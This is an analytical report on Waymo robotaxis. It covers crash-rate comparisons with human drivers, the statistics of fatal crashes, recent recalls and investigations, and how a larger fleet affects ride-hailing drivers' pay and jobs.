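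Kusano and colleagues found 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

For most of the period Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, while people often don't report even injury crashes to the police. To make the figures more comparable, the three researchers read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted the doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's rate, and still judged 78% of the 736 incidents (from all companies) too minor to report. Waymo had 64 of the remaining crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

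The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on just two crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was also slightly higher than human drivers', but it is based on three crashes, which is too few to mean much. Waymo now has five times the mileage and reports 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with the 65 it would expect from human drivers.

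Based on Waymo's newest figures, its vehicles had about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. They had about 183 injury crashes of any severity, where human drivers would have had 1,024. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, nearly half of all its injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169.

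In most rear-end crashes involving a Waymo vehicle, the other driver runs into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though this difference could be due to chance.

### How the human benchmark works

A crash count alone says little while the fleet is growing. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its rate per mile fell. But a rate needs a human rate beside it, and nobody records human driving as closely as Waymo records its own. Waymo's researchers build their benchmark in four steps:

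1. They take police-reported crashes from the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles such as lorries.
2. They count the vehicles in those crashes and divide by the miles people drove on the same kinds of road.
3. For injury crashes, they raise the result to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates never reach the police.
4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes.

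In 2022, police across the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make its robotaxis look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

The allowance for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% lower than its human benchmark of 3.77, which includes the allowance. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

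Location matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from Waymo's focus on the dense districts it serves, which is reasonable because people also crash more there. If the wider region's rate applied, with the same allowance, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%, which is still large.

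Waymo's benchmark also covers only surface streets, so the percentages say nothing about how safely its vehicles drive on freeways.

Newer cars crash less and protect people better, which could make a robotaxi fleet's driving look safer than it is. Di Lillo and colleagues checked for this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so vehicle age explains little of the gap.

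The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Comparing robotaxis with that average is the right way to judge whether they make a city's roads safer, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo makes the second comparison in simulation, because nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive.

Waymo's vehicles carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A human-driven car always has someone in it who could get hurt, so some of Waymo's advantage on injuries comes from having fewer people on board. This can't be the main explanation, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%.

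The empty miles also reduce the safety benefit for a city as a whole. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile a passenger travels, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger trip, compared with someone driving directly in their own car.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore examines what kinds of crash self-driving vehicles have, rather than how many. It draws on 2,450 reported incidents from all companies and compares the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the written accounts into standard types.

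Jang claims a difference only where it holds under several definitions of a reportable crash, and two differences do:

- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 23% to 46% of the share they have among human drivers.
- Crashes involving a single vehicle made up 19% to 56% of the human share.

In rear-end crashes above a set severity, the self-driving vehicle struck the vehicle ahead about one-eighth as often as it was struck from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

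This agrees with the findings of Kusano and of Teoh and their colleagues, but a mix of crash types can't show that a vehicle is safe. If a company's vehicles crashed twice as often in every category, the mix would stay the same.

The companies also write the crash accounts, and this affected the AI model. It recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the self-driving vehicle had run into the other party. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end result.

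Jang also found that a tow is poor evidence of a serious crash. Only the self-driving vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, even though the self-driving vehicle is more often standing still when the crash happens. Operators tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. This may be why several of the Ojai's crash reports mention a tow.

### Why deaths are hard to assess

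Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can go a long way without one and still be no safer than human drivers. Suppose the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile and they happen independently. The chance of none in n miles is then e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record still leaves plausible:

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The US had 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. To show the same against a lower human rate of 1.1, it would need about 270 million miles.

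These figures are only a guide, because they compare deaths with fatal crashes and include freeways. Local data from Teoh and colleagues are a better match. In the areas and years they studied, drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways and counting each vehicle in a crash separately. Against that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

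Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving Waymo from 2021 to 2024, but that is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. Over the 50 million miles studied, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting in traffic, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but human benchmarks count every vehicle involved regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include it. With one fatal crash, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and bringing it down to 1.26 would take roughly 375 million miles.

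Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough mileage for a meaningful result on deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries. For deaths alone, it points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo Driver avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is encouraging, but the result depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces what people and vehicles would have done.

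The Ojai has driven far too few miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Ten million miles without a fatal crash would only rule out a rate above 30 per 100 million miles, about 24 times the US average. How soon that changes depends on the number of vans in service. At 150 miles a day each, 5,000 Ojais would cover 240 million miles in about ten and a half months.

### Investigations and recalls

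Since late 2025, Waymo has filed at least five recalls over how its vehicles drive. Waymo owns the vehicles, so a recall usually means changing their software or restricting where they go.

| Problem | Filed | Vehicles | Sixth generation included? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off before a school bus had finished its stop | December 2025 | 3,067 | No | Software update |
| Driving into flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Yes | Restrictions based on weather and maps, with a final fix to follow |
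| Entering construction zones on freeways | July 2026 | 3,871 | No | Software update |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Yes | No freeway driving for now |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Yes | Probably a software update before the filing |

**School buses.** NHTSA began investigating after a media report of a Waymo car that didn't stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), describes vehicles that stopped correctly but set off again too early. It also mentions features meant to keep robotaxis from holding up buses, and these apparently contributed to the early starts.

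*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) identifies the 3,067 recalled vehicles as Jaguars. The Ojai had no rider-only service at the time.

The fix may not have worked. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The Ojai shares much of that software, so its absence from the original recall doesn't show that it handles school buses better.

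**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), both generations could do the same on faster roads. The same day, Waymo began keeping vehicles away from such roads when flood risk was high. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

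**Freeway construction.** In April, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo traced this partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It updated the fleet in June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reasoned that the Ojai should not be affected because it has a newer system. The recall filing, however, says vehicles were left out because they weren't capable of driverless freeway operation. A van that doesn't use freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone, regardless of how its software would handle one.

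After Waymo's June update, its vehicles still entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Rivers also describes a vehicle that briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police officers holding back traffic. California's DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the two new recalls, which cover both generations, on 21 November. Rivers writes that Waymo had already solved one of the two problems when it filed. That was probably the problem with hand signals, since the freeway ban is only a stopgap.

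Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus or closed-lane incidents, so they hardly affect its crash rates. A robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting a child still adds to the miles driven without a crash. The headline percentages may therefore miss a risk to construction workers and schoolchildren, because many such errors could occur before one injures somebody. The same fault can also be present in every vehicle at once, while a careless human driver affects only one.

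In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old near a school, and the child had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported a federal investigation, and Teoh and colleagues note that the National Transportation Safety Board opened one too. The vehicle was almost certainly a Jaguar, because the Ojai had not yet begun driving without a specialist.

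### How far the old record carries over

Much of what made the Jaguar's record good also applies to the Ojai. The software is largely the same, and Waymo uses the same operating procedures. Many human crashes come from speeding, drinking or looking away, which a computer avoids in any vehicle.

The hardware's effect on safety is less certain, because the Ojai's new sensors give the software different data about the same street than the older sensors did. An error that appears only in an unusual combination of light, weather and traffic could take millions of miles of driving to find.

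Safety also depends on the vehicle itself. Its weight and tyres affect braking and handling, and the shape of its front affects how badly a pedestrian gets hurt. The Ojai may be safer for cyclists because its sliding doors can't swing open into their path, although passengers can still step out in front of a bicycle.

Jang's paper on insurance pricing treats every major software release as a new risk, because it changes the driver overnight, which never happens to a population of human drivers. It also warns against assuming that a record from Phoenix will hold in a city with different streets. Its model estimates each city's crash rate partly from that city's own data and partly from other cities' data. After 116 million miles, a city's own data got a weight of only 12% to 46%. An estimate for the Ojai, which has perhaps 10 million miles, some in new cities, would have to rely even more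 on the older fleet's record.

Waymo acknowledges that its safety figures come from cities without appreciable snow, so they can't show how either generation compares with human drivers on icy roads in places like Denver.

Waymo says it tests every new combination of hardware and software against set criteria for the vehicle itself, its driving and the way Waymo operates it. The company then sets out the evidence in its safety case. It doesn't rely on past crash rates to approve new hardware, but it uses later crash data to check whether the approval was right.

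The fifth generation's low injury rate is good evidence that this process works for ordinary driving. The school-bus and freeway recalls show its limits. Waymo approved the original software in both cases and then, at least for freeways, approved a fix that didn't solve the problem. Waymo does not appear to have published the test results it used to approve the Ojai.

Outsiders may soon be able to check the Ojai's safety record. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city and a list of its crashes, and it opened in Denver and San Diego with only Ojais. If it adds those cities to its data page while they still use only the van, their figures will be a separate record for the Ojai.

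## What does a larger robotaxi fleet mean for workers?

A larger robotaxi fleet will probably leave taxi and ride-hailing drivers with less work than they would otherwise have had, and it creates far fewer jobs than it could replace. It is less clear how much drivers have lost so far. Since Waymo arrived, drivers' pay has fallen in Los Angeles but recently risen in San Francisco. Neither result isolates the effect of robotaxis in general or the Ojai in particular.

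### What a cheaper van changes

Robotaxis operate without a driver, whoever builds them. The Ojai's lower cost affects how cheaply Waymo can offer rides and how many vehicles it can afford.

American ride-hailing drivers earned an average of $15.78 per trip, before expenses, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise, which collects data from drivers. Waymo avoids that payment but pays for the vehicle and the staff who look after it. The Ojai saves Waymo about $2.10 a ride compared with the Jaguar, based on the earlier estimates of about $3.50 per ride for the Ojai and $5.60 for the Jaguar.

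That is close to the difference between Waymo's prices and Uber's. The price-comparison company Obi made more than 94,000 simulated ride requests in the Bay Area last winter, according to New Market Pitch's *How's Waymo doing these days?* The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft* reports that Waymo cost 12.7% more than Uber and 27.3% more than Lyft. At San Francisco's median price of $16.95, 12.7% is $2.15. Waymo could therefore roughly match Uber by passing the whole saving on to riders, though it has little reason to while people pay more. Some riders may already consider the two prices equal, since a 15% tip to an Uber driver would more than cover the difference.

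Obi also found that Waymo was catching up on waiting times. A larger fleet should shorten them further, because the nearest free car is likely to be closer. This depends on how quickly Waymo can get Ojais from Zeekr and through the Mesa plant.

Sergio Avedian, who writes for ride-hailing drivers, told the student newspaper The Urban Legend (2026) that a robotaxi can drive 22 hours a day and replaces three to four people. That schedule adds up to nearly four 40-hour working weeks every week, but a robotaxi isn't busy all that time. Waymo's vehicles averaged about 125 rides a week in August. Assuming a full-time driver completes two trips an hour, or 80 a week, one robotaxi does the work of about 1.6 drivers.

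At that rate, Waymo's 4,000 vehicles do the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers, and the 20,000 it wants by the end of 2027 would do the work of about 31,000. Many people drive part-time, so the losses could be spread across more drivers, with each losing less work.

Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) describes research that found driver-based platforms still more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi fleets. One likely reason is that Uber doesn't pay for drivers' cars when demand is low, while Waymo owns enough vehicles to meet peak demand. Human drivers may therefore keep more of the work at busy times. A cheaper van weakens Uber's advantage because it costs Waymo less to leave it parked.

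### Replaced rides and new rides

These estimates assume that every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have paid a human driver, but some would have walked, taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home. If robotaxis provide 15% of the rides in a market and all of those rides replaced rides with human drivers, the drivers have lost 15% of their rides. If none did, the market has grown by nearly 18% and human drivers carry as many people as before.

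Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* found from credit card data that Waymo took over 14% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco in the first two weeks of January 2025. Uber's share had fallen from 63% at the end of 2023 to under 55%, and Lyft's from 35% to 31%.

Other estimates come from YipitData, a research firm that analyses emailed receipts. A chart from the investment firm BOND, based on YipitData's figures, shows Waymo with 27% of bookings in April 2025, but only within the part of San Francisco that it served. Darth Sahara's *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026) reports more recent YipitData estimates, which put robotaxis at 15% of spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's paid trips in California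 grew from 122,000 a week at the end of 2024 to 315,000 a week in June 2026, so the newer San Francisco figure is presumably lower because it covers a wider area.

YipitData has also studied whether Waymo's rides are new. Its *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix, comparing 268 who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

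| Average per person, January to June | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rides, people who adopted Waymo | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11.0% |
| All rides, people who did not | 12.9 | 11.4 | −11.6% |

Uber trips fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, 13.8% among adopters and 13.2% among the others. If the adopters' total rides had fallen as the other group's did, they would have taken about 20 rides in 2026 instead of 25. They took at most nine rides with Waymo, so on this comparison they would not otherwise have taken more than half of those rides.

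The comparison can't prove that Waymo caused the extra rides. Someone who moves house or gives up a car might try Waymo because they need more rides, and without Waymo, human drivers would have provided those rides. The adopters were also unusually heavy Uber users, so people who try robotaxis later may behave differently.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

Gridwise is the main source on drivers' earnings, and its results have changed over time. In its data quoted by The Urban Legend, hourly pay fell in every robotaxi city between July 2024 and July 2025, with the largest drops in San Francisco (6.9%) and Austin (5.3%). Gridwise Analytics (2026) then examined Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast in cities with robotaxis, and gross hourly pay was declining in three of the five cities while rising nationally.

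Some drivers report much larger losses. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* describes experienced drivers in Austin whose earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year. Drivers who have lost a lot are more likely to talk about it, but a city average can also hide heavy losses among drivers who work where robotaxis operate.

The newest figures look better for drivers in San Francisco. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* finds that drivers there earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2024. The median price riders paid stayed the same, but the platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. Uber and Lyft may have given up some income to compete with Waymo for passengers and keep their drivers.

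In Los Angeles the platforms' fee rate fell by only 3.3%, compared with 46.3% in San Francisco and 12.9% in Phoenix. Robotaxis have a similar market share in all three places, so this alone can't explain why the platforms cut their fees so much more in San Francisco. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports from Gridwise data that Los Angeles drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Their lower total pay could come from shorter hours as well as from lower hourly pay.

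Higher average pay could also hide lost jobs, because the average leaves out drivers who have quit. If a third of a city's drivers quit, those who stayed could each earn more even as drivers' total earnings fell.

Gridwise acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other influences on these markets. One is the number of drivers. Underscore SF notes that it rose in the San Francisco region during and after the pandemic, leaving fewer trips for each driver. Another is the price of fuel, which a driver quoted in The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Keeping More Than Half the Fare in Some Cities* said had risen almost 40% since the Iran war. Higher fuel prices reduce what drivers keep, but they don't explain a fall in gross pay, which is measured before expenses.

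### The jobs that robotaxis create

A human driver also cleans the car, refuels it and notices when something is wrong, and a robotaxi company has to pay other people to do this work. Leah Kaplan, who worked on a study of these tasks at George Washington University, said in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that it is easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before."

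Depot workers clean, charge and repair the vehicles. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) includes one worker's account of finding human faeces on the back seat, and worse. According to AV Club's *Inside the poo-festooned human labor that keeps Waymo rolling*, the worker was an anonymous contractor, so the account gives a sense of the work but not of typical pay or conditions. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some of these workers used to drive for Lyft. The job gives them a new source of income, but without a ride-hailing driver's freedom to choose when to work.

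Waymo also employs autonomous specialists for road tests, and staff who recover stranded vehicles. These jobs exist whichever model it uses. A larger fleet will need more cleaners and mechanics.

Factory jobs in Ningbo and Mesa depend more directly on the Ojai, because importing more vans creates more work at both plants. If Waymo bought more Hyundais instead, more of the carmaking jobs would be in Georgia, though Mesa could still install the self-driving equipment.

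### What remote assistants do

When the Waymo Driver encounters something it can't interpret, it can request advice from a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants answer specific questions and don't watch vehicles continuously. They don't steer the vehicle, and it can reject their advice. A specialist Event Response Team in the United States deals with emergency crews and the aftermath of collisions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle.

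In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. They worked from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. In a letter described by Hawkins, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts that half of the assistants were in the Philippines.

Keeping 70 remote assistance workers on duty around the clock takes about 294 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40. The fleet was giving 400,000 rides a week, which would take 5,000 full-time drivers giving 80 rides each. Remote assistance therefore provided about 6% as many jobs as driving would have, and only half of the remote assistance jobs were in the United States.

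Critics are also concerned about safety. A message takes a median of 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a vehicle and an assistant abroad, compared with 150 milliseconds within the United States. At 25 mph, a car covers about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. This delay would matter a great deal if someone in Manila were steering, but much less if the person is only advising a vehicle that controls its own brakes.

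Senator Markey questioned seven companies and published his findings on 31 March, describing "a patchwork of safety practices" and a lack of transparency across the industry (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants overseas, and a "substantial share" of its assistants had no US driving licence, according to Techyes. Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a driving licence, so those in the Philippines may have learned to drive under different rules. In February, CleanTechnica (2026) noted that Waymo had not said whether its Philippine staff were employees or contractors, which makes their pay and job security harder to judge.

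### The laws that drivers and unions want

Drivers' groups want to slow the growth of robotaxis or make the companies pay for its effects. In Atlanta, a drivers' union has asked for a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport and a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to fund job training and other help for drivers. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the union had no hard data on lost income and relied on drivers' complaints and screenshots.

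If every city charged such a fee, it would raise $13 million to $26 million a year from Waymo's roughly 500,000 weekly rides. That is about $2,000 to $4,000 for each of the 6,250 full-time drivers whose work those rides could replace, which might pay for a training course but not a year of lost wages. The fee probably wouldn't stop Waymo from expanding, because even a $1 fee is less than half of what an Ojai saves per ride.

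The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, go further and want a trained human on board self-driving vehicles. California's legislature passed union-backed bills to require this in heavy lorries, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The union has backed a similar requirement for robotaxis in Boston. The Ojai has a seat and controls for such a person, but paying one would remove Waymo's main saving. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that drivers' unions rallied against the company in Cambridge, near Boston, in October 2026, and that several groups warned a transportation committee about job losses and safety.

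Uber has become an unlikely ally of some unions. It wants any company offering robotaxi rides to run a "hybrid network" that also includes human drivers. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Uber's lobbyists in New Jersey proposed that humans drive at least 85% of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot. Waymo has no human drivers, so it would probably need a partner such as Uber, and the rule would protect Uber's business as well as drivers' work. Manny Pastreich, who leads the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said the pressure had helped delay robotaxis but that the union wasn't counting on Uber's support to last.

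Research summarised by UCLA Anderson Review suggests that adding self-driving cars to a ride-hailing fleet could harm or benefit drivers, depending on how the platform assigns trips. If the platform sends robotaxis to the busiest districts first, for example, drivers may spend more time waiting, and a quota on rides wouldn't prevent that.

Waymo replies that hybrid rules are unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities. It doubled its federal lobbying to more than $1 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Road to Autonomy. Other supporters emphasise the benefits to passengers and cities. Some blind people value robotaxis because there is no driver who could refuse their guide dog. *Mayor Lurie Announces Next Phase of Waymo Operations on Market Street*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office, presents Waymo as part of the effort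 to bring people back downtown. These are good reasons to allow robotaxis, but they don't address what happens to drivers' incomes.

### San Diego

Waymo's first public rides in San Diego were all in Ojais. The city's transport agency opposed the service. Months before the launch, *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026) reported that ride-hailing drivers and labour groups also opposed it, partly over jobs. A drivers' group that wants a fee or a cap on robotaxis there would probably have to persuade the state, because the city can't impose a cap.

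By early December, no one appeared to have published figures on San Diego drivers' earnings since the launch. The service had been open to everyone for less than two months, and Gridwise's five-city comparison doesn't include San Diego. If vans there are as busy as the rest of the fleet, every 100 of them would give about 12,500 rides a week, about as many as 156 full-time drivers.

San Diego could provide better evidence than the older markets, where Waymo expanded over several years. Researchers could compare drivers' trips, hours and pay before and after September 2026 with those in a similar Californian city without robotaxis. They would need to include drivers who quit, and ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled. This would show how robotaxis affected drivers' work in San Diego, but not whether a fleet of Jaguars would have had the same effect.
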